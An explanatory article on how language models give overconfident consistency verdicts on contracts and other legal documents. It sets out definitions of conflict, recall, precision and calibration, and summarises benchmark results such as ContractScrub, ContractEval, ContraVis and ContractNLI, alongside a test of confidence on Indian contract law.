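# Overconfident consistency verdicts by language models in legal document checking, and the reliance placed on them

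## Consistency verdicts and how their errors are measured

A consistency verdict is a statement by a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that a document does or does not contradict itself. Lawyers ask for these verdicts on contracts, and drafters ask for them on statutes and company policies. Researchers have also begun using language models to look for contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which an AI developer says how its model should behave. The model often answers without qualification that there is or isn't a contradiction. Such an answer is overconfident when it is worded with more certainty than the model's record of right and wrong answers supports. Measuring that record requires deciding what counts as a contradiction, which is less obvious than it looks.

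### What counts as a conflict

Take an invented contract for the supply of machine parts, with two schedules and a clause that ranks them:

> Schedule A, paragraph 3. The Buyer shall pay each invoice on the 30th day after its date.
>
> Schedule B, paragraph 7. The Buyer shall pay each invoice on the 45th day after its date.
>
> Clause 12. Where the Schedules differ, Schedule A prevails.

For an invoice dated 1 March, Schedule A requires payment on 31 March and Schedule B requires it on 15 April. The buyer cannot do both, but clause 12 resolves the difference in favour of Schedule A, so the buyer pays on 31 March. A contract contains a conflict when two provisions apply to the same situation and cannot both be followed, even after exceptions and precedence rules are taken into account. This contract would contain one without clause 12, but a model that reports the two dates as a conflict while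 the clause is there has produced a false conflict.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, put nearly the same definition into logical notation. Two rules $i$ and $j$ are inconsistent if

$$\exists s:\ A_i = A_j \ \wedge\ P_i(s, C_{ij}) \ \wedge\ P_j(s, C_{ij}) \ \wedge\ \mathrm{UNSAT}\big(Q_i(s, C_{ij}),\, Q_j(s, C_{ij})\big)$$

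Here $s$ is a concrete situation (the invoice of 1 March), $A$ is a rule's level of authority, $P$ is the condition under which the rule applies, and $Q$ is what the rule then requires. $C_{ij}$ is everything elsewhere in the document that bears on the two rules, such as exceptions and worked examples. UNSAT means that no behaviour meets both requirements. The condition of equal authority has the same effect as clause 12. Where a document ranks its rules, the higher one prevails and the pair is excluded.

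The word "on" matters in the payment clauses. If they said "within 30 days" and "within 45 days", a buyer who paid on day 20 would obey both. Aires, Granada and colleagues (2019), in *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations*, define a conflict as a pair of contract clauses that cannot both be complied with, yet one of their examples is a prototype due by 1 May 1998 in one clause and by 12 June 1998 in the other. Delivery in April satisfies both, but they count the pair as a conflict because a supplier can meet the later date while missing the earlier one. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) recounts a related objection by the legal theorist Hamner Hill that a test of joint compliance cannot detect conflicts involving permissions, since nobody has to use a permission. If the 45-day clause gives the buyer a right to wait, it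 does conflict with a 30-day deadline. The definition above covers that case if a permission counts as followed only when its holder can use it without breach.

In *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd* (2021), a dispute over a cargo of fuel oil, the Court of Appeal restated the English test for whether contract terms are inconsistent. A term that merely qualifies another is not inconsistent with it, but two terms are inconsistent if a court cannot fairly and sensibly give effect to both. Judges can disagree about how the test applies. The judgment recounts an earlier case in which a mortgage offer tied the interest rate to the base rate plus 1.99%, while the lender's printed booklet allowed it to vary the rate for any of eight reasons. The trial judge thought the booklet qualified the offer, but the Court of Appeal found the two inconsistent. An answer key for testing language models will contain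 some pairs like these, and a verdict marked wrong on one of them may be defensible.

The English courts first ask whether two terms are inconsistent and only then apply the clause that says which prevails. American government contracts follow the same order. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause *Order of Precedence-Uniform Contract Format* (1997) resolves "any inconsistency" by a fixed ranking of the contract's parts, with the specifications last. A lawyer who uses the word this way would say that the machine-parts contract has an inconsistency that clause 12 resolves, but under the definition used here it has no conflict. A model's count of false conflicts can therefore depend on how the question is worded.

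### Three claims in one answer

Suppose clause 12 is missing and a model replies, "The agreement is internally consistent." A reader can infer at least three things from that sentence.

"I found no conflict" describes a search, and it can be true even if the search was very careless. "There is no conflict" describes the contract, and here it is false. "I checked every provision" describes how much ground the search covered. Even if true, it gives less assurance than it seems to, because a conflict is a relation between provisions. A contract with 60 provisions has 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs, and a model could process all 60 provisions in order without ever comparing Schedule A with Schedule B. Even comparing every pair would not quite be enough, because whether the two schedules conflict depends on a third provision, clause 12.

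A clean verdict is a consistency verdict that no conflicts were found or that none exist. It is a false clean verdict if the document contains a conflict, even if the verdict is modestly phrased. For example, "I found no conflicts" is a false clean verdict on the contract without clause 12, though the sentence may be literally true.

Auditors have a convention for part of this problem. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISSA 5000 Supplemental Guidance* (2025) contains example reports for accountants who vouch for companies' sustainability statements. It separates reports that give "limited" assurance from those that give "reasonable" assurance. The limited kind includes a section summarising the work done, which a bare verdict of "internally consistent" lacks.

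### Recall, precision and the worth of a clean verdict

To count wrong verdicts, a tester needs documents whose conflicts are already known. Testers usually create these by putting errors into documents on purpose, called planted errors. Aires and colleagues had volunteers copy a clause from a real contract and edit the copy until it contradicted the original.

In an invented example, a tester gives a model 1,000 contracts, 100 of which contain exactly one conflict each. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model reports at most one conflict per contract, and whenever it reports one in a faulty contract, it correctly identifies the conflict.

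| | Contract has a conflict | Contract has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a conflict | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Model gives a clean verdict | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, here 70 of 160, or 44%. Someone holding a clean verdict cares instead about the share of clean verdicts that are right, here 810 of 840, or 96%.

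The 96% accuracy is high mostly because 90% of the contracts contain no conflicts. A program that printed "no conflicts" for every contract without reading any would be right 90% of the time. The data of Aires and colleagues are more imbalanced, with 228 conflicting pairs of clauses and 11,329 non-conflicting ones, so the same program would be right on 98% of the pairs without finding any conflicts.

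If the proportion of faulty contracts changes, the same model still catches 70% of the faulty contracts and clears 90% of the sound ones.

| Share of contracts with a conflict | Precision | Share of clean verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 96% |
| 50% | 88% | 75% |
| 90% | 98% | 25% |

If $p$ is the share of contracts with a conflict, $r$ the recall and $c$ the share of sound contracts that the model clears, the last column is

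$$\frac{(1-p)\,c}{(1-p)\,c + p\,(1-r)}$$

Medicine calls this quantity the negative predictive value. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* works through a test that detects 90% of the sick and clears 80% of the healthy. If 5% of people have the condition, 99% of negative results are right, but this falls to 89% if half of them have it. Recall also depends a little on the population, a complication that *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes and sets aside. The dependence may be larger for contracts. A long agreement assembled from several templates plausibly contains more conflicts than a two-page one, and harder ones to find. Both differences would make a clean verdict less likely to be right on the documents where people most want one.

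A single long document may contain several conflicts, and calculating how many may remain after a clean audit requires the recall.

### Calibration, for one finding and for a whole document

Stated confidence is the certainty that a model expresses, in words or as a number. Accuracy is how often the model is right. Calibration is how closely the two agree. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A tester checks calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and measuring the share of correct answers in each group. In this invented example, each group holds 100 answers.

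| Stated confidence | Right answers out of 100 | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61 | −1 point |
| 70% | 68 | +2 points |
| 80% | 74 | +6 points |
| 90% | 77 | +13 points |
| 99% | 82 | +17 points |

The model's confidence is some guide to its reliability, since accuracy rises with confidence. But at the top of the scale, answers given at 99% confidence are wrong 18 times in 100, when they should be wrong only once. The average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs, is 7.8 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error, and it gives larger groups more weight when group sizes differ. An unqualified "there are no conflicts" comes with no confidence figure, and a reader will probably place it near the bottom row.

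A well-calibrated reviewer can still miss every inconsistency. If the idle program from the previous example added "90% confident" to each of its 1,000 clean verdicts, it would be perfectly calibrated but have a recall of zero.

Calibration on single findings also transfers poorly to whole documents. In the contract with 1,770 pairs of provisions, suppose a model is justifiably 99.9% confident that any given pair is free of conflict. If the pairs were independent, the probability that all of them are free of conflict would be 0.999 to the power 1,770, or about 17%. Real pairs are not independent, and most concern unrelated matters, so the true figure could be much higher. Without more information, the 99.9% implies only that confidence in the whole document cannot exceed confidence in the least certain pair. A verdict that a document *does* contain a conflict needs only one solid finding,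 however unsure the model is about everything else. A test that measures confidence in individual findings can therefore provide a good deal of information about reported conflicts but very little about clean verdicts.

### Errors of commission and omission

Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong and a check would have revealed the error. It overlaps with what psychologists call automation bias, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the standard division of the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

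In the first error, the model reports a conflict that clause 12 already resolves, and the lawyer accepts the verdict and redrafts Schedule B. In the second, clause 12 is missing, but the model reports no conflict and the lawyer lets the contract go out for signature.

A missed conflict is harder to notice than a falsely reported one. A reported conflict cites passages, so the lawyer can open paragraphs 3 and 7, look for a clause saying which one prevails, and reject a false report within minutes. A verdict of no conflict cites no passages, so the lawyer can check it only by redoing the whole review, which is the work they hoped to avoid. The mistake may stay hidden until the buyer and seller dispute an invoice.

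Errors that are harder to notice are not necessarily more common. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed drugs in nine simulated cases, each containing one dangerous prescription. The software gave no help in some cases, correct alerts in others, and in the rest missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. Students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions without help and 78% when the software failed to flag them. False alerts had the larger effect: students withheld the safe drug in 64% of cases, against 7% without help. Each alert named the drug and linked to a reference work that would have exposed the mistake, and the students had been told to double-check. Giving people a passage to check makes checking easier, but many still skip it. Because the participants were students in a simulation,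 the direction of the effects carries over to lawyers checking contracts better than their size does.

Evidence is mixed on whether automation encourages people to accept false assurances more than false alarms. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites a report that clinicians are most inclined to stop looking when a machine calls a case normal, the medical counterpart of a clean verdict. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found a similar tendency in language models. They asked models to audit computer code for security holes and added false notes, some claiming that a safety check was present (false assurances) and others that one was missing (false alarms). One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Six of seven models in a follow-up also disputed false alarms more often, though another model, qwen-plus, had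 shown the reverse. The false assurances cited specific lines of code, so a lack of citations cannot fully explain the pattern. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, which suggests that it could have caught most of the false assurances during the audits but did not check them.

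## Errors that models miss in contracts: ContractScrub, ContractEval and ContraVis

In the table of 1,000 hypothetical contracts, the reliability of a clean verdict depended on the model's recall. Three research groups have measured recall, or something close to it, on real commercial contracts. They asked models to list errors or find particular clauses, then counted what the models missed. None asked a model to certify a whole contract as free of conflicts, so estimating the reliability of a clean verdict from their figures requires further calculation.

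### The last check before signing

Before the parties sign an agreement, a lawyer usually "scrubs" it, reading it once more for errors left over from earlier drafts. In the machine-parts contract, the lawyer might find a clause that requires delivery by the "Delivery Date", a term the contract never defines, or one that refers to paragraph 6 of a schedule that ends at paragraph 5. In *ContractScrub*, Bang, Fielding and colleagues (2026) turned scrubbing into a test for language models. They expected it to suit the models because it is routine work that requires close attention to long documents.

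Neither of those slips is a conflict in the sense used here, because neither involves two provisions with incompatible requirements. ContractScrub covers misused terms and wrong cross-references as well as inconsistent language, so a model's recall on conflicts alone could be higher or lower than its overall score. But a lawyer who asks whether a contract is consistent probably wants to know about the other slips too.

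*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model trained by the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, describes how the test works. Nine lawyers took 44 contracts from CUAD, a public collection of agreements that companies had filed with the American securities regulator. They recorded the defects already in the contracts and then inserted more. The finished test has 3,014 items in nine categories. One category, with 1,505 items, requires the model to list the terms that a contract defines, so those items are not errors. The other 1,509 items come to about 34 per contract.

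Including existing defects makes the test more realistic than one with only planted errors. It also makes the answer key less certain, because nobody knows how many existing defects the nine lawyers overlooked. Measured recall is the share of the *recorded* errors that a model finds.

The testers ask a model about one category at a time. The headline score is macro-average recall, the mean of recall across the categories, so a category with 1,505 items counts as much as one with 50. The score may still overstate the models' performance. Listing defined terms is plausibly the easiest of the nine tasks, and if a model did it perfectly, a macro-average of 0.60 would mean an average recall of 0.55 in the other eight.

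According to the conference abstract of *ContractScrub*, only one frontier model scored above 0.60. According to the version that Bang and colleagues released on 20 August 2026, only one model reached 0.75. Both statements could describe the same results if one model scored at least 0.75 and all the others scored 0.60 or below. The later version may also include a newer model.

Chen and colleagues ran ContractScrub on several more recent models. The last column of the table gives the same models' scores on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam.

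| Model | ContractScrub (%) | Bar exam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 95.9 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 56.3 | 90.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.9 | 86.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5 | 77.3 |

None of these scores is near 0.75, possibly because of differences in settings, such as how long a model may reason before it answers. At least four of the six people who built ContractScrub also worked on the Thomson model, but that model came fourth, so the test does not obviously favour it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best bar exam result of the seven models but scored below 60% on ContractScrub, which is a reason not to judge a model's proofreading by its legal knowledge.

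What would a score like GPT-5.4's mean for a clean verdict? If the model listed every defined term, its average recall on the other eight categories would be about 61%. Suppose that it finds each error with probability $r$, independently of the others, and raises no false alarms. It gives a false clean verdict only if it misses all $k$ errors in the contract, which happens with probability

$$(1-r)^k$$

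With $r = 0.61$, the probability that the model misses every error is 39% for a contract with one error and 6% for a contract with three. For a contract with 34 errors it is practically zero, although the model would still miss about 13 of them. ContractScrub's contracts contain so many errors that even a mediocre model would hardly ever call one clean. A contract nearly ready for signature presumably contains far fewer, so the same recall would produce many more false clean verdicts. If some contracts are hard to read throughout, a model that misses one error in them is more likely to miss the rest, so assuming independence understates the probability of a false clean verdict.

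### How much human reviewers miss

People also miss many of the planted errors when they check documents, so a recall of 61% may not be as poor as it sounds. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested both models and people on nine kinds of Chinese financial documents, including contracts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the errors from examples supplied by finance experts, and five experts then checked them. The simplest errors were slips such as impossible dates. Others, such as misused terms, required financial knowledge to detect. The hardest were reasoning errors, such as contradictory clauses or growth figures that disagreed with a table elsewhere in the document.

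| Kind of error | Human recall | GPT-4o recall | Human precision | GPT-4o precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 61% | 79% | 83% | 39% |
| Financial knowledge | 45% | 52% | 85% | 43% |
| Reasoning | 44% | 57% | 85% | 28% |

The human reviewers found fewer errors of every kind than GPT-4o, now an old model, so a clean verdict from one of them would also be weak evidence, at least about contradictory clauses. Most of the errors they reported were real, whereas more than half of GPT-4o's reports were wrong.

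The comparison has some flaws. GPT-4o had largely written the errors it was looking for, which may have helped it. Reviewers also had to name the type of error correctly to get credit, so marking the right sentence with the wrong label counted as a miss. The human figures match 20 errors found out of 33, 17 out of 38 and 11 out of 25, which suggests that reviewers were tested on only about 100 errors, compared with 4,123 in the full test. The figures still rule out the assumption that a careful human reader would catch nearly everything the models miss.

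### Answers that a clause does not exist

A model that reports "No conflicts found" is claiming that something is absent. Models often make simpler claims of this kind, for example when they tell a buyer's lawyer that a contract has no clause capping the seller's liability. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such answers are wrong. It gave 19 models the full text of 102 CUAD contracts and asked 41 questions about each, such as whether a party may end the agreement without cause. The models had to copy out the relevant sentences exactly or reply "No related clause." Law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, had already marked the right passages.

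Of the three tests, this one comes closest to requiring a clean verdict, because "no related clause" is a claim about the entire contract. But the task is easier than looking for conflicts, because the model only has to recognise one passage without comparing it with another.

Liu and colleagues report how often each model answered that a clause was absent when it was present. The rate was 7.1% for GPT-4.1, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.1% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest rate was 30.6%, for a compressed (AWQ) version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

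These rates must be percentages of the questions that have a clause to find, so GPT-4.1 denied about one existing clause in 14. Liu and colleagues define the rate as a proportion of "test cases", which could also mean all the questions. But *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) counts 2,938 questions (70.3%) in the same test set without an annotated answer, which leaves 1,244 (29.7%) with a clause to find. (Liu and colleagues give a total of 4,128 questions, but 102 contracts times 41 questions is 4,182, so they probably swapped two digits.) If the rate covered all the questions, even a model that denied every existing clause would reach only 29.7%, below the reported 30.6%.

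The other scores in ContractEval make it possible to work out how far a reader could trust the answer "no related clause". Liu and colleagues report two averages of precision $P$ and recall $R$, called F1 and F2, of which the second gives more weight to recall. Here recall is the share of marked passages that the model copied out in full. The definitions

$$\frac{2}{F_1} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R}, \qquad \frac{5}{F_2} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{4}{R}$$

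combine to give

$$\frac{3}{R} = \frac{5}{F_2} - \frac{2}{F_1}$$

GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.641 and F2 of 0.672 imply a recall of 69% and a precision of 60%. The precision can then be used to estimate how often the model returned a passage when there was nothing to find. The last three columns below are estimates of this kind, and assume that Liu and colleagues pooled all the questions when calculating F1 and F2.

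| Model | Existing clauses denied | Existing clauses copied in full | Passage returned where no clause exists | "No related clause" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 69% | 20% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 62% | 32% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 1.1% | 71% | 48% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ | 30.6% | 35% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 31% | 84% | 100% |

Gemini had a low rate of false denials, but it returned irrelevant text for about half of the questions that had no answer. Google's small Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. Liu and colleagues call its false denial rate of zero "impressive", but the model seems to have achieved it by almost never replying that a clause was missing, which made its correct denials too rare to be much use. The compressed Qwen model, by contrast, seldom returned irrelevant text but overlooked nearly a third of the clauses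 entirely.

The percentages in the last column are high partly because most of the clauses are absent from a typical contract. The average contract in the test has about 12 of the 41 clauses, so a program that always replied "no related clause" would be right 70% of the time. If GPT-4.1 denies 7.1% of the clauses that are present, a lawyer who checked the whole list with it and accepted every "no" would overlook an average of 0.9 clauses per contract, even though each "no" is 96% likely to be right. With the compressed Qwen model, the lawyer would overlook nearly four.

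The clauses that models overlook may also be the important ones. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with nearly the same overall scores as GPT-4.1, had an F1 of about 0.9 or better on naming the parties and the governing law, but close to zero on uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property. F1 does not distinguish between wrongly reporting that a clause is absent and copying it incompletely, so in some of those cases the model may have found part of the text, which would still help a lawyer find the clause.

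Written reasoning before the answer reduced false denials in most of the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested. In the compressed 8B version, the false denial rate fell from 30.6% to 12.5%, but F1 also fell, from 0.475 to 0.187, so the model was getting more of its answers wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested models from around mid-2025, and developers have since replaced all the leading ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which appear in the ContractScrub table, are successors to models in this test and could have much lower rates of false denial. They would still face a trade-off between denying that real clauses exist and returning irrelevant ones, so a low rate of false denial means little unless the rate of irrelevant results is also reported.

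### Contradictions between distant paragraphs

*ContraVis* (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) tested for contradictions alone, whereas ContractScrub also covers other mistakes and ContractEval does not cover contradictions. ContraVis is a program that shows a lawyer possible contradictions in a contract, with the passages side by side, because conflicting provisions may be dozens of pages apart.

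The program first links two paragraphs if one cites the other, as in "subject to Section 3.2", or if a small language model rates their content as very similar. It then gives the paragraphs and their links to GPT-4.1, which lists possible contradictions and quotes the passages involved. For comparison, Sante and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the plain text of the contract, with a prompt of the same structure. They used four CUAD contracts and planted five contradictions in each.

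| Pages | Paragraphs | Found by GPT-4.1 alone | Found with linked paragraphs | False positives, alone | False positives, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 208 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 31 | 270 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 47 | 517 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 55 | 403 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 6 | 13 |

The links raised recall from 40% to 75%, while precision hardly changed, going from 57% to 54%. Five of the seven extra contradictions came from the two longer contracts, where GPT-4.1 alone found only 2 of 10. Four contracts are too few to establish that length was the cause, since they differ in other ways as well. But in a much larger test by He and colleagues, F1 also fell with length, from 40% to 17% as documents grew from about 2,500 words to about 50,000.

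The way Sante and colleagues planted the contradictions probably exaggerates the benefit of the links. They built the same kind of network for the original contract, picked the paragraphs with the most links, and had GPT-4.1 write a contradiction from each paragraph and its neighbours. Nearly every planted contradiction was therefore in a place the program would later direct the model to. A real conflict might be between two paragraphs that neither cite each other nor use similar words, and the links would not help the model find it.

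Recall on real conflicts could be lower for GPT-4.1 alone as well. Sante and colleagues kept a planted contradiction only if a small model trained to recognise contradictions gave it a score of at least 0.70, which removes subtle cases. The detection prompt also told GPT-4.1 to report too much rather than too little, which a lawyer who just asks whether a contract is consistent does not do.

Some of the 13 reports counted as false positives may be genuine contradictions that were already in the original contract text. Sante and colleagues scored the reports automatically and counted any that did not overlap with a planted contradiction as false. Contracts in CUAD also have defects of their own, which the lawyers who built ContractScrub recorded.

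Other extra reports were probably false conflicts. Three contract lawyers from a Brazilian firm each tried the program for about half an hour, and one said it sometimes flagged a rule and its exception as a contradiction. This is much the same mistake as reporting the 30-day and 45-day payment terms while ignoring clause 12. Sante and colleagues suggest that this mistake accounts for some of the extra reports. They accept the extra reports in exchange for higher recall, because a lawyer can discard a false one with limited effort. The program gives each report a confidence score, but they warn that the score is uncalibrated.

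GPT-4.1 reported at least two contradictions in every contract, with or without the links, so it never judged a contract consistent. Every contract also contained planted contradictions, so the test cannot show how often GPT-4.1 would clear a sound one. In the 47-page contract, GPT-4.1 on its own listed two contradictions, one real and one false. A lawyer who corrected the first, dismissed the second and assumed the list was complete would sign a contract that still contained four contradictions.

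## Stated confidence and correctness in legal tests

A lawyer who cannot tell whether a model's list of errors is complete may rely on the model's stated confidence. This helps only if the model states less confidence when it is wrong. Three legal tests from 2026 provide evidence on this, but all of them covered single points, such as whether a contract permits copying, rather than the consistency of a whole document.

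### Confident errors about Indian contract law

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 short scenarios about Indian contract law to ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, the search engine Perplexity, and the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp. They used the consumer versions because those are what students, lawyers and the public use. WhatsApp did not show which model was answering. They based the scenarios on decided cases but removed names, dates and places so that a model could not simply recognise the case. Each answer had to include a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

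In one scenario, a seller breaks a contract. Without notifying the seller, the buyer hires a third party to complete the deal, then sues for the cost. The claim fails because an Indian statute amended in 2018 requires at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity cited a 7-day notice period that does not exist.

John and colleagues summarise the results with a High-Confidence Error Rate (HCER):

$$\mathrm{HCER} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given with confidence of 9 or 10}}{\text{all answers}}$$

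| System | Right answers | Right on the ten amended-law cases | Mean confidence | Wrong answers given at 9 or 10 | HCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 (88.3%) | 7 | 9.4 | 4 of 7 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 (76.7%) | 6 | 8.8 | 9 of 14 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 (68.3%) | 5 | 9.1 | 19 of 19 | 31.7% |

Meta AI gave a confidence score of 9 or 10 to every answer it got wrong. Its 19 wrong answers therefore averaged at least 9, and if its mean of 9.1 covers all 60 answers, the 41 right ones averaged at most 9.2. The score would have given a reader very little help in spotting the errors.

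Ten of the scenarios depend on the 2018 amendment and related recent law. John and colleagues designed them to mislead models, which they expected to fall back on the much larger body of older judgments. All three systems did worst on these cases, but each made only one more error there than on the ten cases about damages and contract terms. A difference of one case in ten could easily be chance, so the test is weak evidence that the amendment itself caused the extra errors. John and colleagues also give no separate confidence figures for these cases, so it is unclear whether any of the systems stated lower confidence on them.

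The HCER does not measure calibration, as John and colleagues point out. It depends on how often a model is wrong and how often it is confident when wrong. A model that rated its confidence at 8 for every answer would have an HCER of zero even if all 60 answers were wrong. If 9 means 90%, a model that rated every answer 9 and got 54 right would be perfectly calibrated, but its HCER would be 10%, worse than GPT-5.2's.

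Judging calibration also requires the number of right answers given at 9 or 10. John and colleagues do not report this number, but the mean confidence sets limits on it. If the scores were whole numbers, GPT-5.2 must have given at least 41 answers at 9 or 10 to average 9.4. It gave at most 57, because three of its wrong answers had lower confidence scores. Four of these confident answers were wrong, an error rate of between 7% and 10%, which is close to what a score of 9 or 10 should mean. The same calculation gives 16% to 39% for Perplexity and 32% to 59% for Meta AI. The test is therefore good evidence that Meta AI was badly overconfident and fairly good evidence that Perplexity was overconfident, but it shows little wrong with GPT-5.2's confidence.

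The prompt may have raised all of these scores. John and colleagues told each system to act as a "Senior Jurist" equivalent to a justice of India's Supreme Court and to give "a definitive verdict". They accept this possibility but describe no comparison with a neutral prompt, so the size of the effect is unknown. One scenario depended on whether the amendment covers contracts made before it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, then recalled that judgment in late 2024, which left the law unsettled. John and colleagues expected a reliable system to flag the uncertainty, although they had demanded a definitive answer. Meta AI treated the point as settled, with a confidence of 10. A lawyer who asks "Is this contract consistent, yes or no?" may similarly push a system towards a definitive answer.

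### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, uses the right answers as well as the wrong ones. A tester who sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by stated confidence calculates it as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions about contracts.

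| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points | 9 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3 |
| 60% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 10 points | 1 |
| | | | | **ECE** | **13 points** |

The ECE depends on the number of groups, a limitation that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) mentions. If the tester put all 100 answers into one group, the average confidence would be 87% and the accuracy 76%, so the ECE would fall to 11 points. It would fall because the model is underconfident when it states 60% confidence, and in a single group this cancels some of its overconfidence at other levels.

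A low ECE can also be useless to a reader. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the example of a model that attaches its average accuracy to every answer. If the model above attached 76% to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a reader could not tell from its confidence which 24 answers were wrong. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 50% means that the confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table scores 57%, so its confidence helps only slightly.

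Splitting answers into more groups never lowers the ECE below the one-group figure, which is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. This gap therefore gives a minimum ECE for each system in the Indian test. If a mean score of 9.1 stands for 91%, Meta AI's ECE was at least 91 − 68.3, or about 23 points. The minimum is 11 points for Perplexity and 6 for GPT-5.2. These figures are rough because the prompt didn't tell the systems that 9 out of 10 should mean a 90% chance of being right.

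### Contradictions in nondisclosure agreements

ContractNLI is a public collection of nondisclosure agreements, each checked against the same 17 statements. One statement is that the receiving party may share confidential information with its employees. Annotators marked whether each contract entails, contradicts or does not mention each statement. Under the same labels, the machine-parts contract with clause 12 entails "The Buyer must pay on the 30th day", contradicts "The Buyer may wait until the 45th day" and does not mention payment in euros.

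This is closer to a consistency check than the Indian scenarios are, because the model has to compare a statement with the text of a contract. But it is easier than looking for conflicts, where the model has to find both provisions itself instead of being given a statement to check.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ContractNLI to compare nine language models with JEV, a service from TypeSafe AI. JEV chooses among options that the user supplies instead of writing text, and can return a probability for each option. Every system received the full text of 123 contracts, with all 17 statements at once, for a total of 2,091 judgments. The correct answer was "contradiction" in 220 of them.

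| System | Overall accuracy | Contradictions recognised | "Not mentioned" recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 61.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.6% | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.5% | 63.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.4% | 55.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8% | 74.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 62.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.2% | 73.6% | 74.6% |
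| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.0% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| JEV | 77.4% | 77.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 74.2% | 67.3% | 72.4% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a system detects contradictions, which make up only about a tenth of the judgments. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate system but detected only 135 of the 220 contradictions, while JEV, with the second-lowest accuracy, detected 170. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 99. The models ran with different settings (Astra had a high reasoning budget and Luna had none), so the table ranks these configurations rather than the models at their best.

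JEV had higher recall but also produced many false contradictions. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues took one statement from each of 93 contracts and asked four of the systems about it twelve times. The contract and the statement stayed the same, but the request varied. Some requests included only that statement, and others included all 17. The last two columns below come from combining the figures that Zhang and colleagues report for each kind of right answer.

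| System | Same answer all 12 times | Of these, right | "Contradiction" all 12 times | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 84 of 93 | 67 (80%) | 23 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 of 93 | 66 (86%) | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 of 93 | 64 (89%) | 13 | 10 |
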